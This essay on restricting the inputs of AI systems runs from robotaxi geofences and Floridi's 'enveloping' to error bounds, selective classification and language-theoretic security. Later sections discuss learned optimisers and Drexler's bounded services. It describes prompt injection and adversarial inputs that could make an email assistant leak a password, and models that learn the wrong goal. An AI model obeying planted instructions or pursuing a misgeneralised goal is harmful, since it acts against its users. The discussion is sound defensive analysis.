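# Restricting the input environment to keep AI tasks narrow

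## Changing the inputs instead of the model

Restricting the input environment can make an AI system more reliable by controlling what reaches it. Most current AI systems are learned models, which means their behaviour comes from training on large numbers of examples. They tend to do well on inputs that resemble those examples and can fail, sometimes badly, on inputs that do not. Developers can improve the model, or they can leave it unchanged and limit its inputs, for example with a map boundary for a self-driving car, a check on who sent an email, or a form with fixed fields instead of free text. The practice is older than machine learning, and the industries that use it describe it in different terms. An example from robotaxis introduces most of these terms.

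### A trip that leaves the approved roads

Waymo's driverless taxis only take trips within an approved service area. Let's Talk Autonomous Driving, a public-education site, describes two checks that enforce this limit. Passengers cannot select a destination outside the area, and the route-planning software will not produce a route that crosses the geofence, the area's boundary on the map. A trip between two approved addresses can therefore be unavailable if the only road between them runs outside the area. The boundary depends on where the company has surveyed. Test vehicles first record the area in three dimensions, and staff add details such as crosswalk lengths and traffic light positions. In service, each car compares its sensor readings with the stored map.

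The *input distribution* of a system is how often each kind of input reaches it. For a robotaxi, a dry street at noon is common and an ambulance coming the wrong way is rare. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs on which developers trained and tested the system and those it receives in use. A car that had driven only in Phoenix would face a large shift in a Minnesota winter. An *input gate* is any rule or device outside the model, such as the geofence, that decides which inputs or situations reach it. The *accepted set* is everything the gate lets through, which here means every situation that can arise on the approved roads. This set is much larger and messier than it looks on the map, because the geofence limits where the car drives but not what happens there.

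A gate can make two kinds of error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that riders request 1,000 trips in a day and the geofence allows 700. The car could have handled 200 of the 300 refused trips, and those 200 are *false refusals*. On 3 of the allowed trips, the car meets something it cannot handle and the trip fails; those are *false acceptances*. *Coverage*, the share of the requested work that gets done, is 697 in 1,000, or 69.7 percent. Tightening the boundary usually reduces both false acceptances and coverage. An operator can reach zero false acceptances by refusing every trip, so a safety figure for a gated system means little without its coverage. False refusals are harder to count than false acceptances, because a failed trip leaves a record but nobody finds out how a refused trip would have gone.

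### Generalising the model, regularising the world

Waymo responded to unfamiliar inputs on freeways first by restricting where its cars drove and then by changing their software. It began offering freeway trips to riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025 (Waymo, 2025). The following May, after its cars had trouble in freeway construction zones, the company took them off freeways and said the software needed improvement (SFist, 2026). During a six-week recall, described in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), it changed the software to handle closures and construction better. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

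The improvement did not hold. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The next day, another car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) explains that the order added a restriction to the company's permit and applied only in California. Waymo nevertheless stopped freeway rides everywhere it had offered them. It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (ABC News, 2026), so work on the model continued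 while driverless freeway rides were suspended.

The timing helps explain why operators restrict inputs. The spring software repair took about two months and left at least part of the problem unfixed. The November restriction came six days after the first incident and required knowing only where the cars drove into the closure, not why. But it ended all freeway trips, including the great majority that would have encountered no cones.

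If safety engineers cannot show that a vehicle is safe within the operating conditions they have defined, they may need to restrict those conditions further. *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance from the University of York, gives the examples of cameras that work poorly in low, bright sun and stopping distances that change on water or ice. The industry calls the defined conditions the operational design domain (ODD), which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". Hawkins's guidance says an ODD should also describe rare elements that are in scope, such as toll booths and police traffic stops. This bears directly on the November incidents, because an operator that accepts freeways also accepts these elements.

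### Three kinds of input gate

Gates differ in what they check, and the differences decide what kind of regularity they can deliver.

Some gates, such as geofences and limits on weather or hours of operation, exclude situations. They test the surroundings and ignore the content of any particular camera image. In May 2026, SFist reported that Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some of its cars had driven into flooded areas. The test can also be repeated during a trip. Waymo's *Freeway routes*, a help page for riders, warns that a car may leave the freeway partway through if conditions require it. Detection is the weak point of these gates, since a rule against flooded streets works only if the flooding is detected in time. A geofence is easier to apply because a car can locate itself on a map.

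Other gates verify sources. Sender authentication checks whether the domain named in an email has authorised the server that sent it or the key that signed it. An allowlist limits the system to listed senders, sites or inputs. These gates barely restrict content, so an approved sender can write about anything in any style, and can be mistaken, careless or hacked. The inputs become more regular only if known sources behave as expected. When these gates wrongly refuse an input, it typically comes from a legitimate source that the system doesn't recognise.

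The remaining approach is to force inputs into a fixed form. A menu offers six choices, a date field accepts only a date, and a clinic photographs every patient's eye with the same model of camera at the same distance. For text inputs, designers call this a constrained interface, and some developers now put one between an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user) and the material it reads. A fixed form often reshapes an input that a geofence would refuse. The standard camera removes differences in lighting and framing, so the images vary mainly with the eye, as a doctor wants. But information that doesn't fit the form is lost, and this is harder to notice than a refused taxi ride. When a customer with an unusual complaint picks "other", the system continues without the details.

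Real systems combine these restrictions. A bank might take payment instructions only from registered customers, only through a form with typed fields, and only below a certain sum. Each check misses some inputs that another may catch, but each also refuses some legitimate requests.

### From machine-readable type to enveloping

The early examples involved little intelligence. In the late 1950s American banks settled on a set of angular digits, printed in magnetic ink along the bottom of cheques, because sorting machines could not reliably read ordinary print or handwriting. The grocery barcode went into commercial use in 1974. A checkout scanner reads the stripes printed on a packet of chewing gum rather than recognising the packet itself, so manufacturers do the work of making thousands of different products readable in the same way. Industrial robot arms, which General Motors first put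 on a production line in 1961, repeated set motions, so factories delivered each part to the same spot in the same position and put fences around the arms. The fences protected workers and also kept out almost everything that the robots were not set up to handle.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this practice "enveloping" and developed a theory of it. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) borrowed the term from robotics, where a robot's "envelope" is the three-dimensional space it can reach. To envelop a machine is to shape its surroundings around its limited abilities. The standard example is a dishwasher, which can do the work without being a humanoid robot because its waterproof box provides a simple, closed environment. Floridi claims that enveloping was once confined to appliances and factories but has since spread into ordinary life. He argued that if driverless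 vehicles were getting around with less trouble, it was because their surroundings had come to suit them, not because machines had become intelligent.

Eight years later, Floridi (2019) gave the fullest version of the argument in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, which separates two things that make a task hard for a machine. *Complexity* is the amount of computation the task needs, measured in steps and memory. *Difficulty* is the amount of skill it needs, such as fine control of the fingers. Switching on a light is low on both, tying shoelaces is simple but difficult, washing dishes is complex but easy, and ironing shirts is both complex and difficult. Computers cope well with complexity and badly with difficulty. Floridi therefore concluded that the promising route is to turn difficult tasks into complex ones by redesigning the surroundings, even where this gives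 the machine far more computing to do. Nike, for example, made a self-lacing shoe by putting a sensor, a motor and a cable system into it, rather than building a robot that ties laces.

Floridi treated the two responses as a trade-off, in which a more sophisticated machine needs less enveloping. An airport shuttle could plausibly drive itself because airports are highly controlled, but the school bus in Floridi's village probably could not, given snow, country lanes and patchy satellite coverage. Floridi also predicted that driverless cars would become a commodity once people managed to envelop the environment around them.

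That prediction has fared unevenly. The village school bus still has a driver, but Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, according to company figures reported by Sataua. Nobody rebuilt those streets for Waymo, which selected and mapped them. The word "enveloping" tends to blur this difference between changing an environment and selecting part of one. A warehouse designed for robots changes the environment. So do the radio beacons that *Towards Robotic Things in Society* (2019) describes under the label "terraforming", which help a robot or drone fix its position inside a building. A geofence only selects an area, including any roadworks and police stops within it. Selecting an area should cost less than rebuilding it but provide less regularity, and the freeway closures fit that expectation. Waymo's rides also suggest that more of the progress came from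 better models than the 2011 essay allowed for.

*Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019), a review of connected household and industrial devices, describes enveloping as a way to simplify the surroundings, reduce unintended situations and let designers write comprehensive rules. It adds that enveloping can be restrictive and had not yet been proven to work on ethical problems.

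Floridi worried that technologies might shape the physical and conceptual environment and then constrain people to adjust to it, because adjusting is the best, or sometimes the only, way to make things work. In *Enveloping the World*, Floridi (2013) asked whether these technologies will empower people or force them to adapt. Corriero (2021), responding to Floridi's books, added that people in such environments may find that they can only react, where before they could act freely. As a remedy, Floridi suggested that people who notice the process can reject its worst distortions and knowingly tolerate others, especially temporary ones, while they wait for a better design.

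Restricting inputs can shift work from the machine to the person, which is easy to miss when measuring a gate. If a rider walks four blocks to an approved pickup point, or a patient rewords a symptom until it matches a menu, the system records a completed task and coverage looks high. A count of refusals does not include this extra work.

### Accidents and adversaries

Unfamiliar inputs can arise by accident or come from an adversary, someone who chooses an input for its effect on the system. Accidents include a burst water main, a badly lit photograph and a customer typing the date backwards. Forged emails and prompt injections are adversarial. A prompt injection is text that someone plants in material an AI system reads, intending to make the system act against its user's wishes.

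A measured error rate can predict how often accidents will cause failures, but not how often an adversary will. Suppose a gate lets through one harmful input for every 10,000 inputs it receives. If the harmful inputs are accidents and 10,000 inputs arrive each day, the operator can expect about one failure a day, and can check that estimate by testing on ordinary traffic as long as the traffic stays the same. An adversary who discovers an input that gets through can send it 10,000 times. The gate still accepts the same set of inputs, but the harmful one now arrives far more often than it did in the test.

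Gates that work well against accidents may therefore do little against attacks. A San Francisco prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street. Each request was ordinary on its own and one the service would accept, and no boundary on a map could have distinguished it from the others. Source verification helps mainly against attacks, because it makes impersonation harder but does almost nothing about a strange message from an honest sender. Fixed forms can help with both. The standard camera reduces accidental variation, and a field that holds only a date cannot hold planted instructions, though an attacker can still enter a false date.

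A regular environment can also help attackers, because anyone can learn to write data in the format its machines read. Floridi observed in 2013 that pressing problems in cyber-security, e-commerce and financial markets arise in highly enveloped environments, where all the relevant data are machine-readable and programs act on them in fractions of a second.

An input gate can be judged by how stable it keeps the inputs, despite accidents and deliberate attempts to get past it, and by how much of the work people wanted goes undone or becomes work they have to do themselves.

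## Theory: what a limit on inputs can guarantee

Developers measure a system's error rate on one collection of inputs and then use the system on another. An input gate should keep the two collections alike. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how models trained on some data perform on other data, offers a simple rule for how much error the remaining difference can add. The rule covers accidents but gives almost no protection against an adversary. A designer who needs a guarantee against adversaries has to meet a much stricter standard from computer security.

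### The basic bound

Take only the inputs that the gate accepts. Let p(x) be the share of them that are input x in testing, let q(x) be the same share in use, and let e(x) be the chance that the system fails when it receives x. Suppose that no accepted input is more than B times as frequent in use as in testing, so that q(x) ≤ B × p(x) for every x. Then the error rate in use is at most B times the tested rate. The proof takes two lines:

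error in use = sum of q(x) × e(x)

≤ sum of B × p(x) × e(x) = B × error in testing

For example, suppose 10 percent of a taxi service's test trips were at night, but 30 percent of its paid trips are. Night trips are three times as common in paid service as in testing, and day trips are somewhat less common, so B is 3. If the service failed on 0.1 percent of test trips, it will fail on at most 0.3 percent of paid trips. The rate will be 0.3 percent if every failure happens at night, and 0.1 percent if day and night trips fail at the same rate. Nobody can guarantee a lower limit without knowing when the failures happen.

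Shai Ben-David's *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012) gives the same result with the ratio inverted. The proof requires e(x) to be the same in testing and in use. Researchers usually meet this requirement by assuming *covariate shift*, where the frequencies of inputs change but the right answer to each input does not. Ben-David considers this assumption reasonable for a task such as labelling words as nouns or verbs, but warns that it may fail elsewhere. For example, it would fail for a spam filter if one person reads a newsletter that another reports as spam.

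Because the bound multiplies the tested error by B, it is most useful for systems that already do very well in testing. A tested error of 5 percent and a B of 20 give a bound of 100 percent, which rules nothing out. Ben-David points out this drawback for tasks where some error is unavoidable.

### What a gate adds

Developers who know how the two distributions differ can often correct for the difference. The usual method, importance weighting, would count each night trip in the test data about three times so that the data resemble real use. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the work on this method assumes either that the ratio between the two frequencies has an upper limit or that researchers know the ratio exactly.

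Weighting cannot help with a condition that never came up in testing, because there is no test result to weight. In the bound, p(x) is then zero while q(x) is not, so no finite B works. A gate can fix this by rejecting any input the tests did not cover. For every remaining input, p(x) is above zero, so B can be finite.

In a hypothetical driverless taxi service, riders request 100,000 trips. The developers listed and tested the conditions for 96,000 of them, and the car fails on 0.1 percent of those. The other 4,000 fall outside the list, on icy roads for instance, and the car fails on 5 percent of them. If the service accepts every trip, 96 trips fail in listed conditions and 200 fail outside them, for an overall error rate of 0.296 percent. About two-thirds of the failures come from 4 percent of the trips. A perfect gate, which refuses every trip outside the list and no others, leaves 96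 failures in 96,000 trips, an error rate of 0.1 percent at 96 percent coverage.

Real gates let some outside cases through. If this one misses a quarter of them, perhaps because it relies on a weather forecast, 1,000 icy trips go ahead and 50 of them fail. The error rate among accepted trips is then about 0.15 percent (146 in 97,000). Icy trips make up about 1 percent of the accepted trips and a third of the failures.

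Even one leaked icy trip makes B infinite again, but a cruder argument still gives a limit. At worst the car fails on every leaked trip, and leaked trips make up 1.03 percent of those accepted, so the error rate cannot exceed about 1.13 percent. Ben-David gives a general bound of this kind, in which the error in use is at most the sum of the tested error, a measure of how far the two input distributions differ, and a term for how far the right answers differ. The limit of 1.13 percent is far above the actual 0.15 percent because the car handles most icy trips. But the operator can calculate the limit from the leak rate alone, without knowing how the car behaves on ice.

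### Conditions that the list leaves out

The gate in this example is perfect only for the conditions on its list, and any list short enough to use will omit something. In *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024) describe a driving system's operational design domain with six entries: country, other road users, road type, weather and light, speed, and any additional requirements. One code, for example, describes a car that may drive on American highways, including through construction sites, at less than 60 km/h, by day or night, in wet or dry conditions, but not in ice, snow or fog. The scheme leaves out wind and temperature. It also assumes that a car that can handle a type of road can handle the markings, edges and signs that usually go with it. These choices are sensible in a scheme meant for comparing systems, and Betz and colleagues point to more detailed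 standards for safety approval.

Suppose the taxi service tested only on calm days. Strong wind affects 2 percent of the accepted trips, or 1,920 of 96,000, and the car fails on 5 percent of those. About 96 windy trips fail, along with 94 of the others. The error rate has nearly doubled, to 0.2 percent, even though the gate applied its rules correctly every time. B is infinite, and the operator cannot notice this if nobody recorded the wind.

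A gate makes inputs regular in the respects it checks. It makes them regular in other respects only if those happen to correlate with what it checks. For example, limiting robotaxis to a desert city avoids most ice without any rule about ice, but it doesn't avoid road closures and floods, which robotaxis have already failed to handle.

### Risk and coverage

Earlier work on classifiers that may decline to answer also studied the trade-off between errors and coverage. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) traces this work to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. A *selective classifier* combines a function f, which gives answers, with a function g, which determines whether to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs that g accepts, and risk is the average error on those inputs. The *risk–coverage curve* plots risk against coverage.

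In most selective classifiers, g uses the model's own confidence. An input gate also selects inputs, but from outside the model, so it can be shown on the same plot. El-Yaniv and Wiener's definition of coverage differs from the usage so far because it counts every accepted input, including those the system gets wrong. By their measure, the perfect gate has 96 percent coverage, although only 95.9 percent of riders complete their trips.

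| Gate | Trips accepted | Failures | Error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 296 | 0.296% | 100% |
| Misses a quarter of outside trips | 97,000 | 146 | 0.151% | 97% |
| Perfect | 96,000 | 96 | 0.100% | 96% |
| Refuses all outside trips and a tenth of listed ones | 86,400 | 86 | 0.100% | 86.4% |

The last row shows what an operator might get by tightening a leaky weather rule until no icy trip gets through. Since perfect gates are rarely available, the practical choice is between this stricter gate and the leaky one. The leaky gate refuses 3,000 trips and prevents 150 failures, or 20 refused trips per failure prevented. Tightening it refuses another 10,600 trips and prevents about 60 more failures, or nearly 180 refused trips for each. That may be worthwhile if a failure means a collision, and excessive if it means a car that stops and waits for help. Most of the refused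 trips would have gone well. For example, the car would have completed 3,800 of the 4,000 outside trips that the perfect gate refuses.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked how much coverage remains if the operator requires zero error. They assume noise-free data and a learner that chooses among candidate rules, one of which is exactly right. The learner keeps every candidate that fits all the training examples, and answers only when all of these agree. Since the true rule is among them, every answer is correct. With a finite number of candidates, the share of refused inputs shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. With infinitely many, any learner that guarantees zero error may have to refuse every input. This happens under some input distributions even when each candidate rule just separates two classes with a straight line.

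For neural networks, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) sets a more modest goal. The user chooses an acceptable error rate and a confidence level, and an algorithm uses a labelled sample to find a g that meets both with as much coverage as possible. The guarantee holds only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the sample.

An ideal g would refuse the inputs on which the model fails before refusing any others. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) observes that real selective classifiers don't achieve this ordering, and the formal guarantees give practitioners little guidance on how to get closer to it.

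### When an adversary chooses the inputs

The bounds on error so far average over inputs that arrive by chance. Suppose an email assistant behind a gate has the 0.1 percent error rate, and an attacker keeps resending one message that the gate accepts but the assistant gets wrong. The attacker has then chosen q after the tests ended and put all of its probability on an input that almost never appeared in them, so B is enormous.

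Lowering the average error to 0.01 percent would lengthen a blind search from about 1,000 random tries to about 10,000. Attackers can usually find an error in fewer tries. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gives an example from image recognition in his slides *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). They reproduce photographs from a 2013 paper by Szegedy and others, who altered pictures of a car and a bus until neural networks no longer recognised them. The differences are too small to see, so the slides magnify them. A gate that checked the subject, the lighting and the model of camera would accept both versions of each photograph.

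Security against an attacker depends on the largest e(x) in the accepted set, counting only failures the attacker can exploit. The set must contain no input that causes such a failure. This is a weaker requirement than no failures at all, since an attacker gains nothing if the assistant files a message in the wrong folder. But a single exploitable input breaks the guarantee, and no amount of ordinary test traffic can prove that none exists.

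If source verification cuts attackers' share of accepted mail to 1 percent, the average error rate is at most about 1.1 percent. That low average does not provide much protection when a single message can make the assistant reveal a password. Attackers can also authenticate mail from their own domains.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's unanimous rule would withstand such an attack. It is correct on every input it accepts, not just on average, so an attacker could cause refusals but not wrong answers. However, this guarantee requires the true rule to be among the candidates, which nobody can establish for photographs or prose.

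### Formats simple enough to check completely

For some inputs, designers can get a worst-case guarantee by making the format so simple that a program can check each input completely before doing anything else. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues set out this approach, which they called *language-theoretic security*, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (December 2011). They treat a program's valid inputs as a language in the mathematical sense, a set of strings with exact rules of membership. The program needs a recogniser, which is code that accepts every string in the language and rejects all others.

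Some languages are much harder to recognise than others. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise a record of fixed length. JSON, a common data format in which lists can contain other lists, also requires a stack, a simple kind of memory that keeps track of which brackets are open. Some inputs amount to programs in a full programming language. Checking their validity can be equivalent to the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no general method can answer, however carefully it is programmed or tested. Sassaman and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose the simplest language that does the job, and to treat any extra computing power in the format as a privilege granted to whoever sends the input.

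One of their examples is SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. Attackers have often hidden SQL commands in the text they enter into web forms. Developers tried to screen out dangerous strings with pattern matching, which is too weak to follow SQL's nested structure. The better approach is to define the small part of SQL that an application needs and generate a recogniser for exactly that part.

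The gate must also interpret each input the same way as the system behind it. Sassaman and colleagues describe programs that disagreed about certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity, when one certificate contained several names. OpenSSL, a widely used security library, returned only the first name. Internet Explorer accepted the certificate as proof of identity for two banks named later in it, and Firefox accepted it for any site. A gate that relied on OpenSSL would have approved the certificate for one name while the browser behind the gate accepted it for others. A program can check whether two recognisers agree on every input if the language is simple, but no general method exists for complex languages.

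A form with a date field and a menu meets this standard easily. If the field accepts the 36,525 dates from 2000 through 2099 and the menu has six options, there are 219,150 possible inputs, and developers can run the system on every one. They then know e(x) for the entire accepted set and do not need averages. This works even for a learned model, provided that it always gives the same output for the same input and reads nothing else.

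A format check is of almost no use for photographs. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has a fixed length, so it belongs to the easiest class to recognise. But every combination of pixels is valid, which allows about 10^24,082 images, including the altered bus. To accept only photographs that the model will classify correctly, a recogniser would need an exact definition of what a bus looks like. Developers train models on examples because they have no such definition.

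Free text has the same problem, but worse. It is easy to check that a message consists of 200 keyboard characters, but about 10^395 such messages exist. A program that only stores or displays them works the same way whatever they mean, but a language model acts on their meaning, so for the model, text is closer to a program than to a data record. No grammar can separate a user's request from an instruction that someone else has planted, because both are ordinary sentences.

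Designers can still apply the method by reducing text or images to a few fixed fields before the main system receives them. If another model fills in the fields, that model receives the unrestricted input, and an attacker may control what it outputs. The attacker can then choose only among the 219,150 permitted values. Some of those values may do harm, so Sassaman and colleagues also want programs to check that a well-formed input leads to a permitted next step. They acknowledge that a system with a provably correct parser could still be exploited.

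### Rare events in a growing fleet

A large fleet of cars comes across rare failures by driving enough miles, even if no attacker is looking for them. Suppose a condition the car cannot handle comes up once in 5 million miles. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week covers 5.2 million miles in a year and meets the condition about once. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars drive more than 4 million miles every week. At 4 million, a fleet covers 208 million miles in a year and meets the condition about 42 times, or once every nine days. The input distribution is the same for both fleets, since the condition is equally frequent per mile. The bound on the failure rate still holds, but the larger fleet has more failures because it drives 40 times as many miles.

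If encounters are independent, the smaller fleet has about a 35 percent chance of driving for a whole year without meeting the condition, so it may not find out that the condition exists. A year with no encounters rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only conditions that occur more often than once in about 1.7 million miles. The larger fleet would meet a condition slightly rarer than that about 120 times a year.

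Engineers who encounter a single condition of this sort a few times can repair the software or add the condition to the gate's list. Koopman argues that the difficulty is the number of different conditions, and compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, engineers would see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing would reveal only about 1 percent of them, and fixing those would lengthen the gap between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

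The second car faces what statisticians call a heavy-tailed, or long-tailed, distribution. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) summarises the argument that, if real roads are like that, repairing faults as they appear may never make a car acceptably safe. It is uncertain whether real roads follow such a distribution. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the subject, and Liu and Feng (2022), in *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, complained that the long-tail problem still had no rigorous definition.

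A gate helps with a long tail because it can exclude surprises that nobody has met yet. Suppose half of the 100,000 kinds of surprise occur only in construction zones, which account for few of the miles driven. Keeping the car out of those zones would immediately halve the rate of surprises, whereas a billion miles of repairs improved it by 1 percent. But this works only if the surprises cluster in places that a gate can identify, and Koopman has more recently stressed, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, that many are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car should stop and later drive on when a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, but it should stay where it is when a construction worker holds up a stop sign on a loose pole. A car may have seen plenty of people, poles and stop signs in training without learning that difference, and an operator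 could not exclude all three from a city.

Koopman doubts that companies will solve this by training in the foreseeable future and expects them to keep relying on remote human assistants. An assistant can help only if the car recognises that it needs help, and learned models tend to be over-confident in unfamiliar situations. Part of the argument is circular, because Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data and attributes every mistake not caused by faulty equipment to an edge case. A large number of mistakes therefore can't show that the tail of edge cases is long. Evidence for that would have to come from how often new failures differ in kind from old ones.

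### The numbers that theory leaves open

The taxi example assumed a 5 percent failure rate outside the listed conditions, and the value of the gate depends heavily on that figure. At 0.5 percent, the perfect gate would give up 4,000 trips to prevent 20 failures. At 20 percent, it would prevent 800 failures and cut the error rate by a factor of nine. To measure the rate directly, the operator would have to let the car drive in the conditions the gate is meant to exclude. Simulators and closed test tracks are safer, but as Koopman points out in his slides, they only test situations that someone has thought of.

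B is also hard to measure. Ben-David cites results showing that accurately estimating the ratio between the two frequencies for each input may require unrealistically large samples from actual use. Unlisted conditions make this worse because nobody records them, so nobody can compare their frequencies.

The quantities in the bound also change while people are measuring them. A software update changes e(x), and a new district or season changes q(x). In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warned that every software update and every change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience. Another contributor noted that any inference from accident-free driving assumes that the system and its use stay the same. Koopman estimated in 2018 slides that confirming a rate of one critical mishap per 100 million miles would take about a billion miles of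 testing. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need almost five years, and if its software changed every week, the billion miles would be spread over about 250 versions.

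## Theory: whether narrow inputs keep a learned system narrow

The error bounds assume that the model stays fixed and only its inputs change. Some AI safety researchers have hoped that a narrow task would also produce a narrower model, one less able to do something surprising when an unfamiliar input gets through. Limits that operators add after training don't change the model, so this can happen only if developers apply the restriction during training or if it lets them use a smaller, specialised model.

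### Why varied tasks might favour search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses when training will produce a *learned optimiser*, a model that itself searches possible actions or plans for those that best meet some goal. Many tasks don't need one. A short list of rules is enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, whereas the best chess programs of the time searched through possible moves.

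The worry is that developers choose how to score a model in training but do not directly choose the goal it learns. Suppose an agent learns to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door is red. It may have learned to head for doors or for red things, and its behaviour in training is the same either way. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, an agent that learned to head for red things will navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

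Training can prepare a model for its task in two ways. It can tune fixed responses in advance, or it can produce a model that works out a response on the spot. Fixed responses need tuning for each kind of situation, so variety spreads the effort thinly, while a search procedure works in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues express this in a small formula. Let N be the number of kinds of situation, each needing a completely different response. Training supplies a total amount P of optimisation, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Producing a model that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x), and training divides the remainder among the N situations. Each situation then gets

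(P − f(x)) / N + x

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. This invented example uses P = 10,000, f(x) = x², and the x that gives the largest total.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Tuning per situation | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing when there is one kind of situation, but when there are 1,000, it is best to put all the effort into search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and acknowledge that many of its assumptions are questionable. One is that situations have nothing in common. In driving, braking for a dog and braking for a child are nearly the same response, so the effective N is smaller than the number of situations.

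They infer that highly restricted training tasks might make learned optimisers less likely, but give reasons why this might fail. A training process that favours short descriptions could produce a general maze solver even from a single long maze, because a general method can be shorter to describe than a list of every turn. Tasks that involve people may also encourage search, since predicting people means representing how they pursue goals, and a model could reuse that machinery to search.

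Narrow training data may also contain too little information to determine the intended goal. In the maze example, adding blue doors would have distinguished the two goals. Restricting the task may therefore make a model less likely to search at all, but more likely to search for the wrong thing if it does.

### Drexler's bounded services

One practical way to restrict tasks, according to Hubinger and colleagues, is Eric Drexler's proposal to build many separate AI services instead of one general agent. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that a large enough collection of services, including services that develop new ones, could provide everything people expect from a general agent.

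Drexler expected services to stay narrow mainly because narrow systems are more efficient. Designing a machine well for one job leaves out what other jobs need, so a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. In software, abilities unrelated to the task, such as route planning in a translation system, use computing power and memory. If developers take this into account, training will tend to leave such abilities out.

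Drexler also noted that a system can be controlled at its boundaries. Information missing from a system's inputs will be missing from its outputs, apart from what it can infer, and nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from physics alone. But Drexler added that the information must be absent during both training and use, and an input gate in a finished product restricts only what the system receives in use.

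However, Drexler devoted a section of the report to arguing that a bounded task can safely draw on broad knowledge. Translators need to know about sports, chemistry and people's motives, and translation systems learn from open-ended collections of text, but such a system still only turns one piece of text into another. Drexler expected the same of tasks ranging from driving cars to engineering a city's transport, but left open how many tasks would work this way. Hubinger and colleagues therefore rely on only part of Drexler's proposal, because they need the training to be narrow, whereas Drexler thought a narrow purpose could often be enough.

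The cost argument has held up less well. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later by a reader who still agreed with much of the report, objects that the report neglected foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Adapting an existing general model can be cheaper than building a specialised one from scratch, and keeping the abilities a task doesn't need adds little to the cost. Drexler's own retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, extends the discussion to these models and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. A system can fit that description even if every service in it runs on the same general model.

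### Restricting training and restricting use

Suppose a company takes a language model trained on much of the public internet and puts it behind a form with six options. The form doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. If training produced a learned optimiser, the model still contains it. No experiment is needed to show this, because the form only limits which inputs reach the model.

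Training on narrow data from the start avoids the problem, but it can fail to produce a working model. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks to tell whether the number of ones among 16 particular bits was odd or even. None of the 40 networks trained on this task alone had learned it after 2 billion examples. When the training also included four easier tasks, each covering four of the 16 bits, 27 of 40 networks learned the full task, usually within 200 million examples. The networks probably learned the small tasks first and combined the answers. Michaud and colleagues describe the task as fairly contrived and do not know how often real tasks behave like this.

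Another option is to start with a general model and shrink it. Michaud and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, by removing parts of it and briefly retraining the rest on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, this worked better than training a new model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model (*distillation*). But removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the network had no separate Python section to keep.

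A smaller model is not necessarily narrower. When researchers pruned the networks trained on counting bits as far as possible while preserving one task, the networks often kept some ability at an unrelated task. An extra training step that pushed unneeded neurons towards zero removed that ability in the networks where the researchers tried it. They did not test whether the pruned language models had lost their other skills.

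### A confined taxi with broad training

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) described a self-driving car that benefits from a broad collection of text. Seven months earlier, Michaud and colleagues had used self-driving cars as their example of a system that can do without one. Robotaxis ought to be a favourable case for narrow training, since their operators restrict where they drive and in what weather.

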